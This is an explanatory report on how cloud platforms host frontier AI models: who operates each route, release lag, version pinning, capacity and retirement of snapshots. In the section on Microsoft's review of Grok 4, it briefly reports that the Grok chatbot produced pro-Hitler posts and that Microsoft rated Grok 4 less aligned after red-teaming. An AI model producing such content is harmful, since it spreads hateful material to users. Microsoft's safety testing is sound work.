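# Model versions and safety fixes on cloud platforms: release lag, version pinning and retirement

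## What runs behind a cloud-hosted model name

Large language models are the AI systems behind chat assistants and coding agents. Most businesses use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets the business's own software send text to a model in a data centre and receive its answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train many of the most capable models, each sell API access directly. Customers can also use many of these models through the big cloud companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers them in its Bedrock service, Microsoft in Microsoft Foundry, part of its Azure cloud, and Google in Google Cloud's Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. A bank that already keeps its records with AWS can add a model to the same contract and control access to it with the same logins.

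The copy of a model on a cloud platform can differ from the copy its developer serves. A new version may arrive on the cloud later, an old one may stay there longer, and a safety fix may reach one copy before the other. These differences arise because a model name refers to several separate parts, which more than one company may control.

### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which it buys through Bedrock. When a policyholder types a question, the insurer's software puts it into a request along with the insurer's credentials, the model's name and a system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as what tone the assistant should use and which subjects it should decline. The insurer writes the system prompt and can change it at any time without asking Anthropic or AWS.

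The request goes to an endpoint, a web address where AWS accepts requests for a given region. AWS checks the credentials and the customer's quota, then matches the name to a particular model. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated set of model weights. For example, the last eight digits of claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 are the snapshot's date. Other names are aliases, which the operator can point at a different snapshot over time. A name's format does not always show which kind it is. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of current and retired models, gives dated names for older models and undated ones, such as claude-opus-4-8, for newer ones. Spelling varies between clouds. Bedrock puts "anthropic." in front, and Google replaces the hyphen before a snapshot date with an @ sign.

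Azure adds another layer of naming. A customer creates a deployment, which is its own configured endpoint for a model, and can give it any name; Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* uses "my-claude-deployment" as its example. The customer's software sends that name, and the deployment's settings specify the model version. In Microsoft's example, a deployment of OpenAI's gpt-4o switches from the August 2024 version to the November 2024 version if the customer has chosen automatic upgrades, while the name in the customer's code stays the same. Azure's "API version" fixes the format of the requests, not the model that answers them.

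The next component is the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. They encode the model's skills and its trained tendency to refuse certain requests. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per provider in each region. The Bedrock team owns this account, and the provider cannot access it. After a provider delivers a model, AWS copies the provider's inference and training software into the account. Anthropic therefore cannot edit a model in place on Bedrock. It has to deliver new weights, and AWS has to install them.

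Serving software loads the weights onto chips, divides the chips' time among customers and produces the answer one token (word fragment) at a time. The host may build this software itself. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 runs on an inference engine that AWS built for Bedrock, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). The serving software also affects practical limits such as the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. These limits can change under the same model name. The August 2026 edition of AWS's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the Bedrock model card for a later OpenAI model, listed a context window of 272,000 tokens, and AWS later listed 1,050,000 on the same card. The launch date on the card did not change, and AWS did not say in either edition whether the weights had changed.

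Developers often add safety classifiers, smaller models that check requests or answers and can block them without changing the main model's weights. Anthropic has sold the same weights both with and without these classifiers. In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5 for all customers and described Claude Mythos 5, open only to a small group, as "the same model without those safety classifiers". Whoever controls the classifiers therefore controls much of what the public can get from the weights.

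The host may add its own content filter. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if Bedrock detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may immediately block the request and return an error. Other checks run afterwards. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic flagged by a classifier for up to 30 days for automated analysis. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some customers, and AWS staff may read flagged traffic. AWS can suspend customers who break the rules. The model's developer sees none of this material. Some developers require human review by AWS for access to their models, according to AWS's *Data retention*, so on Bedrock they rely on AWS staff to notice misuse that their own staff would look for elsewhere.

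Customers can also add filters, using Guardrails on AWS's Bedrock or Model Armor on Google Cloud. If the insurer's assistant then refuses a harmless question about an injury, the insurer may struggle to tell which layer caused the refusal. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* traces refusals to the model's safety training, the provider's acceptable-use policy and Bedrock's own protections. The policy is a legal document and blocks nothing itself, but it determines what the other two should block.

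### Who operates each route

A route is one way of reaching a model. On a developer-operated route, the model's developer runs the service, even if a cloud company sells it. On a host-operated route, the cloud company runs the service and sets its lifecycle dates, including the date a version becomes unavailable. Customers can't reliably tell which kind of route they have bought from the brand on the invoice.

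AWS and Google Cloud each offer Claude through both an Anthropic-operated and a partner-operated service. Anthropic lists four platforms as ones it operates: its direct API, Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS and the "Anthropic managed" form of Claude on Google Cloud. It lists Bedrock and the "Google managed" form on Google Cloud as partner-operated, and the partners set the retirement schedules for those two.

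AWS customers can buy Claude in two forms. In the form described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles sign-in, access control and billing, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the customer's prompts. On Bedrock, AWS does all of this, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines. Google Cloud offers the same two forms. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes the Anthropic-managed service as the full Claude platform with Google's login and billing, and states that Google is the data processor for the Google-managed one.

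Anthropic operates both of Foundry's hosting options for Claude, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", although the first name suggests that Microsoft runs the service. The options differ in whose hardware the service runs on. Microsoft agrees that Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor. Customers choose between the options in a menu labelled "Model version", so two "versions" of Claude Opus 5.5 there are the same model in two locations. Anthropic's safety systems cover both. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that content flagged for review could leave the Azure boundary even under the Azure option. According to Anthropic's current guide, retained content, including flagged content, is stored on Azure infrastructure, and only operational data such as classifier scores is stored on Anthropic's own systems.

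Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, and they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. Two models in the same Foundry catalogue can therefore have different operators, with Microsoft running a GPT model and Anthropic running a Claude model.

OpenAI's frontier models first came to Bedrock in 2026, with a limited preview on 28 April (Amazon, 2026). GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 became generally available in June, followed by the GPT-5.6 family in July and GPT-6 Astra on 8 September. AWS runs the models, although its marketplace listing, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, names OpenAI as the seller. AWS also normally sets the lifecycle dates, but its *Model lifecycle* makes an exception for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose dates follow OpenAI's own terms, including exceptions for safety or compliance.

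Google is in a third position because it both develops the Gemini models and owns the cloud that sells them, so no other company is involved between training a Gemini model and selling it to customers. For Claude, Google is only a host, and only on the Google-managed route.

| Route | Who runs it | Who sets lifecycle dates | Who can change the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
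| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, both hosting options | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS for its abuse detection; developer's classifiers unsettled* |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Unsettled* |
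| OpenAI API | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft for the service around the model |
| OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, except for GPT-6.1 Sol | AWS for its abuse detection; developer's classifiers unsettled* |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google |

AWS's documents on abuse detection and data protection do not specify who decides on updates to a developer's classifiers once the model is on Bedrock, or how soon AWS must install them. Anthropic's guide to the Google-managed route does not cover this either.

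The last column concerns safeguards outside the weights. A customer can add filters on any route, but only the developer can change the model's trained behaviour. The asterisks matter because a classifier is what a developer can change fastest after someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On a developer-operated route, the developer can make that change alone. On Bedrock, the developer cannot enter the account where the model runs, so AWS must be involved in the change, but the public documents do not describe how.

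### Capacity, regions and government clouds

Customers on the same route can have different kinds of service. Most pay per token and share capacity with other customers. Others reserve provisioned throughput, a fixed amount of capacity at a fixed price, for steadier speed. Microsoft divides its deployment types into standard and provisioned along these lines, and Bedrock has a "Reserved" tier with a term commitment. Reserving capacity can limit a customer to older models. On Google's managed route for Claude, provisioned throughput needs an endpoint in a single region, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, such endpoints support only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models.

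Cloud providers divide their data centres into regions, and a law or contract may require a customer to keep its data in one of them. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer versions of the same three options: processing in one region, across a wider zone such as the United States, or anywhere in the world. Few models are available with all three. GPT-5.6 Sol's Bedrock card lists single-region processing only in Virginia and Ohio, and a customer in Frankfurt can reach the model only through worldwide routing. InfoQ found no European data zone for Claude in Foundry and quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, had barred the use of Claude through Foundry for this reason.

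Government clouds are separate regions for public agencies and their contractors, with stricter security rules. Microsoft lists two among its Foundry regions, US Gov Virginia and US Gov Arizona, and AWS has GovCloud (US). These clouds have their own model catalogues. OpenAI's GPT OSS models, whose weights anyone can download, became available in GovCloud on 29 April 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Security rules also push government cloud customers towards routes operated by the cloud host. Anthropic tells organisations that need FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, or the Defense Department's comparable levels, to use Bedrock rather than Anthropic's own platform on AWS.

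### One name, several copies

The same model name can refer to different weights, safeguards or retirement dates. Two Azure deployments of gpt-4o may run versions three months apart. Bedrock offers GPT-5.6 Sol in an ordinary form and, since August 2026, as Daybreak Blue, which Amazon describes as the same model with safeguards calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon restricts Daybreak Blue to eligible customers. Bedrock also has two endpoints for Claude, and only one of them serves Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 from its own API on 15 June 2026, but its guide to the Google-managed route still lists the model as deprecated, which in Anthropic's terms means that it still works.

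## How new versions reach the clouds, and how late

Release lag is the time between a developer's first release of a version and the day that version becomes available on a particular route, in a particular region and through a particular deployment type:

release lag = date available (route, region, deployment type) − date of the developer's first release

A new version reaches different clouds and regions at different times. These lags matter for safety because developers train some improvements, such as more reliable refusals, into new weights, and customers go without them until the new version is available in their region.

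### One model, many dates

OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July 2026. Microsoft made them generally available in Foundry the same day, so the shortest release lag was zero days (Microsoft, 2026).

The Bedrock date is less certain. Amazon's running log of OpenAI launches gives 9 July, but AWS's model card for Sol gives 13 July. Classmethod's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna Are Now Supported* (2026), a hands-on test from 14 July, also gives 13 July. The later date is more likely, which would make the lag four days. At first, AWS offered the models only in US regions.

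Customers elsewhere waited longer. On 17 August, 39 days after OpenAI's release, AWS added routing that spreads requests across regions, either within the United States or worldwide. It also began processing Terra and Luna requests inside India that month, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Now On AWS In India, Costs Up To 80% Less*. Terra and Luna reached AWS GovCloud on 24 August, 46 days after release. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026) reported on 1 November that customers could reach all three models from AWS's Canadian regions, with processing somewhere in North America, which did not help organisations that must keep their processing inside Canada.

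The lag also depends on what counts as "available". Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, but only to selected customers at first. Microsoft announced Astra in Foundry the same day through a Limited Access Program. *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), a futurework.blog post, reported that the model was not yet in the blogger's own Foundry account. By 14 September, Microsoft had edited its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), to describe the model as generally available to all customers.

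Azure's lag for Astra was zero days measured to the first announcement and up to 11 days measured to general availability. Bedrock's lag to general availability was five days, since AWS published *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) on 8 September. AWS may therefore have opened Astra to its ordinary customers before Microsoft did, even though Microsoft announced it first. A fair comparison between clouds has to use the same kind of event for each.

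### Capacity and Azure's launch order

Microsoft publishes the order in which a new model reaches Azure's deployment types. Microsoft gives four steps:

1. Global Standard, at launch. Customers share capacity, and Azure may process a request in any region that has the model.
2. Global Provisioned, soon afterwards. Customers reserve capacity, and Azure still routes their requests worldwide.
3. Data Zone Standard and Data Zone Provisioned. Processing stays inside a wider zone, such as the United States.
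4. Standard and Provisioned. Processing stays in one region.

The names are confusing because "Standard" on its own means the regional type, which comes last. Microsoft says regional deployments arrive "as older models retire and capacity is reallocated".

Capacity explains most of this order. The host has to keep chips free for every model it offers. Microsoft can run a global deployment in whichever data centres have room, but a regional deployment needs room in that region, where the chips may already be busy with older models. Customers who stay on an old version therefore help prolong the wait for others in the same region. Microsoft may also turn away new customers in a crowded region to protect the service for existing ones.

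Regional deployment, the last step, can take months. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but Azure customers who needed regional processing waited more than four months for it. Azure had no regional Standard deployments of the model until 31 March 2026, when Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved their regional Standard deployments to GPT-5.1. The model then became available in the eight regions where the old versions had run.

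Microsoft plans for a similar gap whenever it replaces a model. It aims to offer the replacement in Global Standard about 90 days before the old model retires, but only about 30 days before in regions with provisioned capacity. So customers with provisioned capacity get roughly two months less to test the new model on the kind of deployment they use.

Customers may also pay more for tighter control over location. For short prompts, Microsoft charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra in Global Standard and $11 in the US Data Zone. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) describes the same trade-off on Bedrock. Routing across regions gives customers more throughput when demand rises sharply, and for OpenAI's models the worldwide option costs less per token than processing in one region or one geography.

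Launches do not always follow Azure's four steps. Microsoft said GPT-5.4 was available at launch in both Global Standard and the US Data Zone, so at least some Data Zone customers did not wait for step three. By mid-September, Astra was available in Global and US Data Zone deployments, each with shared or reserved capacity. Neither announcement listed a regional deployment. The first three steps can take only a few days, but the fourth still depends on available capacity in each region.

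For OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS instead began with processing in a few single regions and added worldwide routing later. The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services* reported that in June 2026, GPT-5.5 was live in one US region and GPT-5.4 in two. AWS added both models in another region, Northern Virginia, on 11 June, ten days after the Bedrock launch, according to its *OpenAI GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models now available* (2026). Customers who needed processing in one of a model's first regions were therefore among the earliest to get it, but the launch did not help those who needed processing in Frankfurt.

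The most capable model in a family may also be the slowest to reach new regions. AWS brought Terra and Luna to India and GovCloud, but the announcements did not include Sol. Neither AWS nor OpenAI gave a reason. One possible reason is that Sol needs much more hardware for each request, which would make it harder to fit in a small region. Microsoft (2026) charges 25 times as much per input token for Sol as for Luna, but price is only a rough guide to hardware use because it also includes the seller's profit.

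### Government clouds and certification

Government customers on Azure wait longer for new models than commercial customers do. Azure Government does not offer Global Standard, the deployment type that gets new models first, and it lacks some models and versions that the commercial cloud carries. It usually supports one version of a model at a time. When a new version arrives, both versions are available for 30 days, which gives agencies time to test their software and move. Commercial customers can usually try a replacement in Global Standard for about 90 days.

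In Azure Government, Microsoft also upgrades a deployment automatically only if the new version is already available in the same region and deployment type. An agency in Arizona can therefore remain on an old version because the new one has reached only Virginia. On the commercial cloud, Microsoft can automatically upgrade a Standard deployment to a version that its region did not previously offer, because the upgrade itself makes the version available there.

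Dates from AWS GovCloud suggest that security certification, the obvious explanation for government delays, does not impose a fixed wait. GPT-5.4 became generally available on commercial Bedrock on 1 June 2026 and in GovCloud (US-West) two days later, according to AWS (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna reached GovCloud 42 days after commercial Bedrock, going by the launch date in AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

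AWS offered Claude Fable 5.1 on commercial Bedrock and in GovCloud on 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic released it (AWS, *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available*, 2026). Either the service's existing approval covered the new model, or AWS finished the necessary checks before launch. Either way, a government release can keep pace with a commercial one if the companies prepare for it. The six-week wait for Terra and Luna may therefore have had as much to do with capacity or priorities as with certification.

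### Exclusive contracts

A contract can keep a model off a cloud. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made Azure the only big cloud that could offer OpenAI's API models. Azure customers could use GPT-5 the day OpenAI released it in August 2025, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Now Generally Available on Microsoft Azure AI Foundry* (2025). The model was not available to AWS customers through Bedrock.

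AWS did not get OpenAI's best models in 2025, but that changed on 28 April 2026, when it opened a limited preview of OpenAI's frontier models. General availability followed 34 days later. Bedrock's lag was then four days for GPT-5.6 and five for Astra. AWS needed time to build the service, but once it had done so and had the rights, it could add a new OpenAI model within a week.

### Microsoft's review of Grok 4

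A host may also hold a model back to examine it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, days after its Grok chatbot had produced pro-Hitler posts on X. Microsoft, which was preparing to offer Grok 4 on Azure, spent July red teaming it (attacking it to find weaknesses), according to Dataconomy (2025). An unnamed source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft prepared a private preview instead of a general release, although it usually releases OpenAI's new models when OpenAI does.

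Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Azure customers on 29 September, 82 days after xAI released it. *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) describes a month of work with xAI on responsible design, along with Microsoft's own safety tests and compliance checks. Microsoft offered the model as a Global Standard deployment, with its content filter on by default.

Microsoft sold Grok 4 even though the model did poorly in its review. On the model's catalogue page, *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft reported that it was "less aligned" than the other models the company had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft advised customers to use safety instructions and its content filter, warned that the filter might not cover every kind of harm the model could produce, and told them to run their own evaluations before putting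 Grok 4 into production.

It is hard to tell how much of the 82-day delay the review caused. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* suggests only that the testing may have been related to Grok's earlier behaviour. Grok 3 also took about three months to reach Azure, from xAI's introduction of the model in February 2025 to 19 May, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025). That delay came before the July posts, so they cannot explain it. The two cases are hard to compare because Grok 3's launch may have involved setting up a new partnership, but the similar wait is a reason not to attribute all of Grok 4's delay to safety.

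Some of the delay was probably a safety measure, though, and skipping the tests to shorten it would not have been better for customers. The review also meant that customers choosing between models in Foundry could read Microsoft's unfavourable comparison before buying. They would have had less information if Microsoft had launched Grok 4 in July.

### When the clouds are late

Claude Fable 5, which was later suspended and then brought back, reached AWS on the day of its release, 9 June 2026. Bedrock offered it only in Northern Virginia and Stockholm that day, while the Anthropic-operated Claude Platform on AWS offered it across North America, South America, Europe and Asia Pacific. In much of the world, AWS customers could therefore get the model on release day only through the Claude Platform.

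Bedrock customers in Virginia could still lack access to Fable 5. AWS was enabling the model gradually, based partly on how much each account used Bedrock. Customers also had to agree to share data with Anthropic, through a setting they could change only with an API request. Organisations that could not let their prompts leave AWS therefore could not use the model, even in a launch region.

The table gathers the dates for Azure and Bedrock.

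| Model | Developer's release | Route, region or deployment type | Available | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Azure, preview | 19 May 2025 | About 3 months |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Azure, Global Standard | 29 September 2025 | 82 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Azure | Same day | 0 days |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Azure, regional Standard | 31 March 2026 | Over 4 months |
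| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Foundry | February 2026 | Under a month |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Bedrock, Virginia and Stockholm | 9 June 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.6 family | 9 July 2026 | Azure | 9 July 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.6 family | 9 July 2026 | Bedrock, first US regions | 13 July 2026 | 4 days |
| GPT-5.6 family | 9 July 2026 | Bedrock, cross-region routing | 17 August 2026 | 39 days |
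| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 24 August 2026 | 46 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Bedrock and AWS GovCloud | 1 September 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Azure, limited access | 3 September 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Azure, all customers | By 14 September 2026 | At most 11 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Bedrock | 8 September 2026 | 5 days |
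| GPT-6.1 Sol | About 29 September 2026 | Bedrock, from Canadian regions | By 1 November 2026 | At most about a month |

The dates in two rows are less exact. Daily.dev's summary of Microsoft's February update for Foundry lists Opus 4.6 but doesn't give the day. The GPT-6.1 Sol release date is an estimate based on the version label "2026-09-29" in Microsoft's *gpt-6.1-sol*. Microsoft lists that model as generally available, but the label identifies the snapshot and doesn't show when Azure customers first got it.

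The first cloud copy of a flagship OpenAI or Anthropic model usually appeared within five days of the developer's release, and often on the same day. A business that takes weeks to test a new model would barely notice this delay, provided it can accept processing in any available region.

The assumption holds much better for customers who need processing in a particular place. GPT-5.1's regional Standard deployments on Azure came more than four months late, and Google Cloud's single-region endpoints for Google-managed Claude still offer nothing newer than Sonnet 4.6. The assumption also holds for both Grok models on Azure. Specialised models can lag too. Around the end of 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to eligible AWS customers and described its successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, as "coming soon to Bedrock".

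These dates probably make the clouds look faster than they are for the average customer. Most come from launch announcements, which companies publish when the first customers get access. When a model reaches its tenth region, the provider may only add a line to a table of supported regions. Even in the announcements, the delay for government customers varies. Within eight days, AWS brought Terra and Luna to GovCloud more than six weeks late and Fable 5.1 with no delay.

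## Version pinning and provisioned throughput

When a new version reaches a customer's region, the customer can move to it or pin the old one, which means staying on that snapshot until they choose to move or the operator retires it. Businesses usually pin a version because they have tested a product on it and don't want its answers to change. Pinning only partly prevents such changes, and to what extent depends on the cloud and the kind of capacity they bought.

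### What a pin keeps the same

The insurer with the claims assistant may want the model's weights, its interface and its behaviour to stay the same. The interface is the format of requests and replies, including details such as the name of the parameter that limits an answer's length. Behaviour means which questions the assistant answers, how long it takes, and whether it keeps to the layout the insurer's software expects.

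A host can promise fixed weights and a fixed interface because it controls both. Microsoft makes this promise for generally available models in Foundry. It also says that its security patches to the runtime (the software that serves the model) don't affect outputs. It doesn't promise that the assistant as a whole will keep behaving the same way.

The statement about patches covers only security patches to the runtime. An operator can still tighten its content filters, safety classifiers and abuse checks, and a pinned assistant may then refuse questions it answered the week before. The operator can also change speed and capacity limits, as AWS did when it raised the listed context window of GPT-5.6 Sol.

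Hosts often update their serving software. Foundry's Managed Compute service runs open models, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft upgrades the runtime of live deployments in the background, with both security fixes and general improvements, and customers don't have to redeploy (Microsoft, 2026). A customer would struggle to tell whether an upgrade had changed a model's answers, because models usually generate text with some randomness and can answer the same question differently each time.

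Pinning matters for safety because it preserves the weaknesses a snapshot acquired in training, along with its strengths. A new classifier placed in front of the old weights can guard against some of those weaknesses while the snapshot stays pinned.

### Azure's upgrade settings

On Azure, the customer sets the pin on each deployment. Microsoft's *Working with models* describes three settings for deployments that use shared capacity.

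| Setting | When Azure changes the version | If the customer does nothing before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable | Within two weeks of Microsoft naming a new default version | The deployment moves to the default version |
| OnceCurrentVersionExpired | When the current version retires | The deployment moves to the default version |
| NoAutoUpgrade | Never | The deployment stops working |

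If a customer leaves the version upgrade setting unset, Azure treats it as OnceCurrentVersionExpired. An insurer that does this has therefore pinned its model version until it expires, and has also accepted that the model will change then.

Microsoft gives customers who choose the earliest upgrades at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and tells them that behaviour and compatibility may change. They can switch back to the previous major version until it retires. Microsoft recommends automatic upgrades for customers who are still in early testing.

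NoAutoUpgrade is the strictest pin of the three, but it ends when the model is retired, and Microsoft doesn't grant extensions. The last two settings differ in what happens then. One keeps the assistant running on a model that the insurer may never have tested, while NoAutoUpgrade lets it go down. An outage is probably better for an assistant that advises on insurance claims, because somebody will notice it. A shop that uses a model to tidy up product descriptions might reasonably prefer the upgrade.

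Some model families don't have versions in this sense. Meta's Llama models, for example, get a new model ID with each generation, and Microsoft retired both Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B in favour of Llama 3.3 70B. Customers who switch models may also have to change the API version in their code.

### Moving reserved capacity

Customers with provisioned throughput on Azure have more control, because Microsoft never upgrades provisioned deployments automatically. Customers have to migrate these deployments themselves, and Microsoft gives them two ways to do it.

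In an in-place migration, the customer selects a new version for an existing deployment, which keeps its name and size. Azure shifts traffic to the new version over 20 to 30 minutes. During this time, the deployment shows the status "updating" but continues to answer requests. A customer can do this in the Foundry portal when moving to a newer version of the same model. Moving to a different model family, such as from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini, requires the REST API or the command line.

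Alternatively, the customer can create a second provisioned deployment with the new version and move traffic to it at its own pace, which Microsoft calls a multi-deployment migration. The insurer could send 5% of its claims questions to the new model for a week and compare the answers. Once all the traffic has moved, the customer checks that the old deployment has received no calls for five to ten minutes and then deletes it.

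A side-by-side migration costs more than an in-place one because it needs enough quota to run both deployments at once. Both methods need free capacity for the new model, and customers can't change deployment type during an in-place migration. Reserved units carry over because Microsoft lets customers use the same units for different models.

Bedrock is less flexible. According to AWS's *UpdateProvisionedModelThroughput*, a customer who has reserved capacity for a standard model can't switch that reservation to another model. AWS's *Modify a Provisioned Throughput* confirms this for capacity sold in "model units", where the customer can edit only the name and tags unless the model is custom. Upgrading therefore means buying a new reservation, so a customer with months left on the old one has a financial reason not to upgrade.

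AWS never moves Bedrock customers to a new model automatically, whether they use reserved or shared capacity. Customers specify a model in their code, and requests to it fail after its end of life unless they have a private arrangement with the provider. This rule covers models launched since 7 September 2026, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* sets out the same rule for older ones.

AWS restricts pinned Bedrock models before retiring them, though. When it schedules a model for retirement, it puts the model into a notice period called the Legacy state. Customers can keep using the model but can't buy new provisioned throughput for it, so an insurer that expects more claims in winter has to reserve the capacity before the notice period starts. Existing customers may also lose access after 15 days without a request, so an old model kept only as a backup could be unavailable when the insurer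 needs it.

Google Cloud lets Gemini customers choose between fixed versions and aliases that update automatically. For example, gemini-2.0-flash-001 is a fixed version, while the alias gemini-2.0-flash points to the latest stable version. Google lists gemini-2.5-pro as both the alias and the stable version, so customers can't tell from the name whether they have pinned a version. Google blocks new access to a stable version one month before retirement, and requests to a retired version typically return an error.

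Google's automatic aliases apply to Gemini. Customers of Claude on Google Cloud can pin a snapshot by using its dated name.

Google Cloud's *Calculate Provisioned Throughput requirements* ties each capacity reservation to one project, region, model and version. Google Cloud's *Supported models* requires customers to call the exact version ID because reservations don't work with aliases. Google Cloud has also offered reservations for gemini-3-flash-preview, a preview model. Such a reservation guarantees capacity to run the preview but doesn't make the preview permanent.

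A customer can ask Google to move a reservation to another version. Google Cloud's *Purchase Provisioned Throughput* lists a typical time of up to 10 business days for this. The new model must come from the same publisher, so a customer can't transfer capacity from Gemini to Claude. If a safety improvement exists only in new weights, an Azure customer with available capacity could switch its reservation within half an hour, while a Google Cloud customer might wait two weeks.

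### The GPT-4o upgrade of March 2026

In January 2026, Microsoft told customers that it would retire the 13 May 2024 and 6 August 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 31 March. Mamidgi (2026) posted the notice on Microsoft's forum in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*. Microsoft would name GPT-5.1 as the replacement on 9 March and, in the following weeks, upgrade the deployments of customers who had chosen automatic upgrades.

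Microsoft later limited the March date to regional Standard deployments and postponed retirement to 1 October for every other type. Not all customers could have found this easily. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) asked about GPT-4o mini in February, and the forum's automated answer gave only the March date. An accepted answer two days later explained that the date depended on the deployment type.

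The same two snapshots therefore had several different endings on one cloud.

| Deployment of GPT-4o | End date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Standard | 31 March 2026, with upgrades from 9 March | Azure moves it to GPT-5.1, or it stops working if the customer has opted out |
| Global Standard and Data Zone Standard | 1 October 2026 | Azure upgrades it, or it stops working if the customer has opted out |
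| Provisioned, all types | 1 October 2026 | It stops working unless the customer has migrated |
| Fine-tuned copy of the August 2024 version | 1 October 2027 | It stops working |

Regional customers had the least opportunity to prepare, because Microsoft brought GPT-5.1 to regional Standard only through the upgrade, in seven US regions and one Swedish region. A company could test GPT-5.1 in advance on a global deployment, but if its rules kept customer data in Sweden, it would have had to test with made-up data and wait until after the switch to send real requests to GPT-5.1 there.

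The upgrade caused errors for at least one customer. Nijenhuis (2026), in *Sudden OpenAI errors on gpt-4o*, reported on 27 March that about 20% of his company's requests had been failing since two that morning. According to the error message, "max_tokens", the parameter his software used to limit the length of answers, was not accepted and "max_completion_tokens" had to be used instead. His company had not changed its code and was calling a deployment of GPT-4o, which accepted the old parameter.

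A Microsoft moderator explained that while Azure upgrades a deployment, some requests reach the new model and others reach the old one. About 12 hours after the errors began, Nijenhuis wrote that Azure had upgraded the model to GPT-5.1 and that his team hadn't noticed.

He found out because the new model rejected max_tokens, the parameter that limits answer length. Software that never set the parameter would have sent requests that both models accepted, so its users could have received answers from two different models that morning without any error. In reply to Mamidgi, another Microsoft moderator had described the differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as changes in behaviour that wouldn't break the API, but requests that used max_tokens did fail. Microsoft's promise of a fixed interface applies to one version and ends when Azure replaces that version.

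Azure could upgrade deployments up to 22 days before a version's retirement date, even though the name OnceCurrentVersionExpired suggests that a customer will keep the version until then. Nijenhuis's deployment changed four days early, but he didn't give its upgrade setting, so it might have been set to upgrade sooner anyway. A customer relying on OnceCurrentVersionExpired should be ready by the start of the upgrade period, since the upgrade may happen before the published retirement date.

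Suppose a second company ran the same GPT-4o snapshot in the same region on provisioned capacity. Nothing would have changed for it on 31 March. It would have had another six months to test GPT-5.1 and choose when and how to migrate. But if it had not migrated by 1 October, its service would have gone down.

Customers without reserved capacity could also get those six months. Global Standard customers, who share capacity, got them, and regional Standard customers could get them by moving to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Microsoft left in place until October. Regional customers had to make the move themselves, so a company that missed the retirement notice would have missed this option too.

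### Preview models and redirected names

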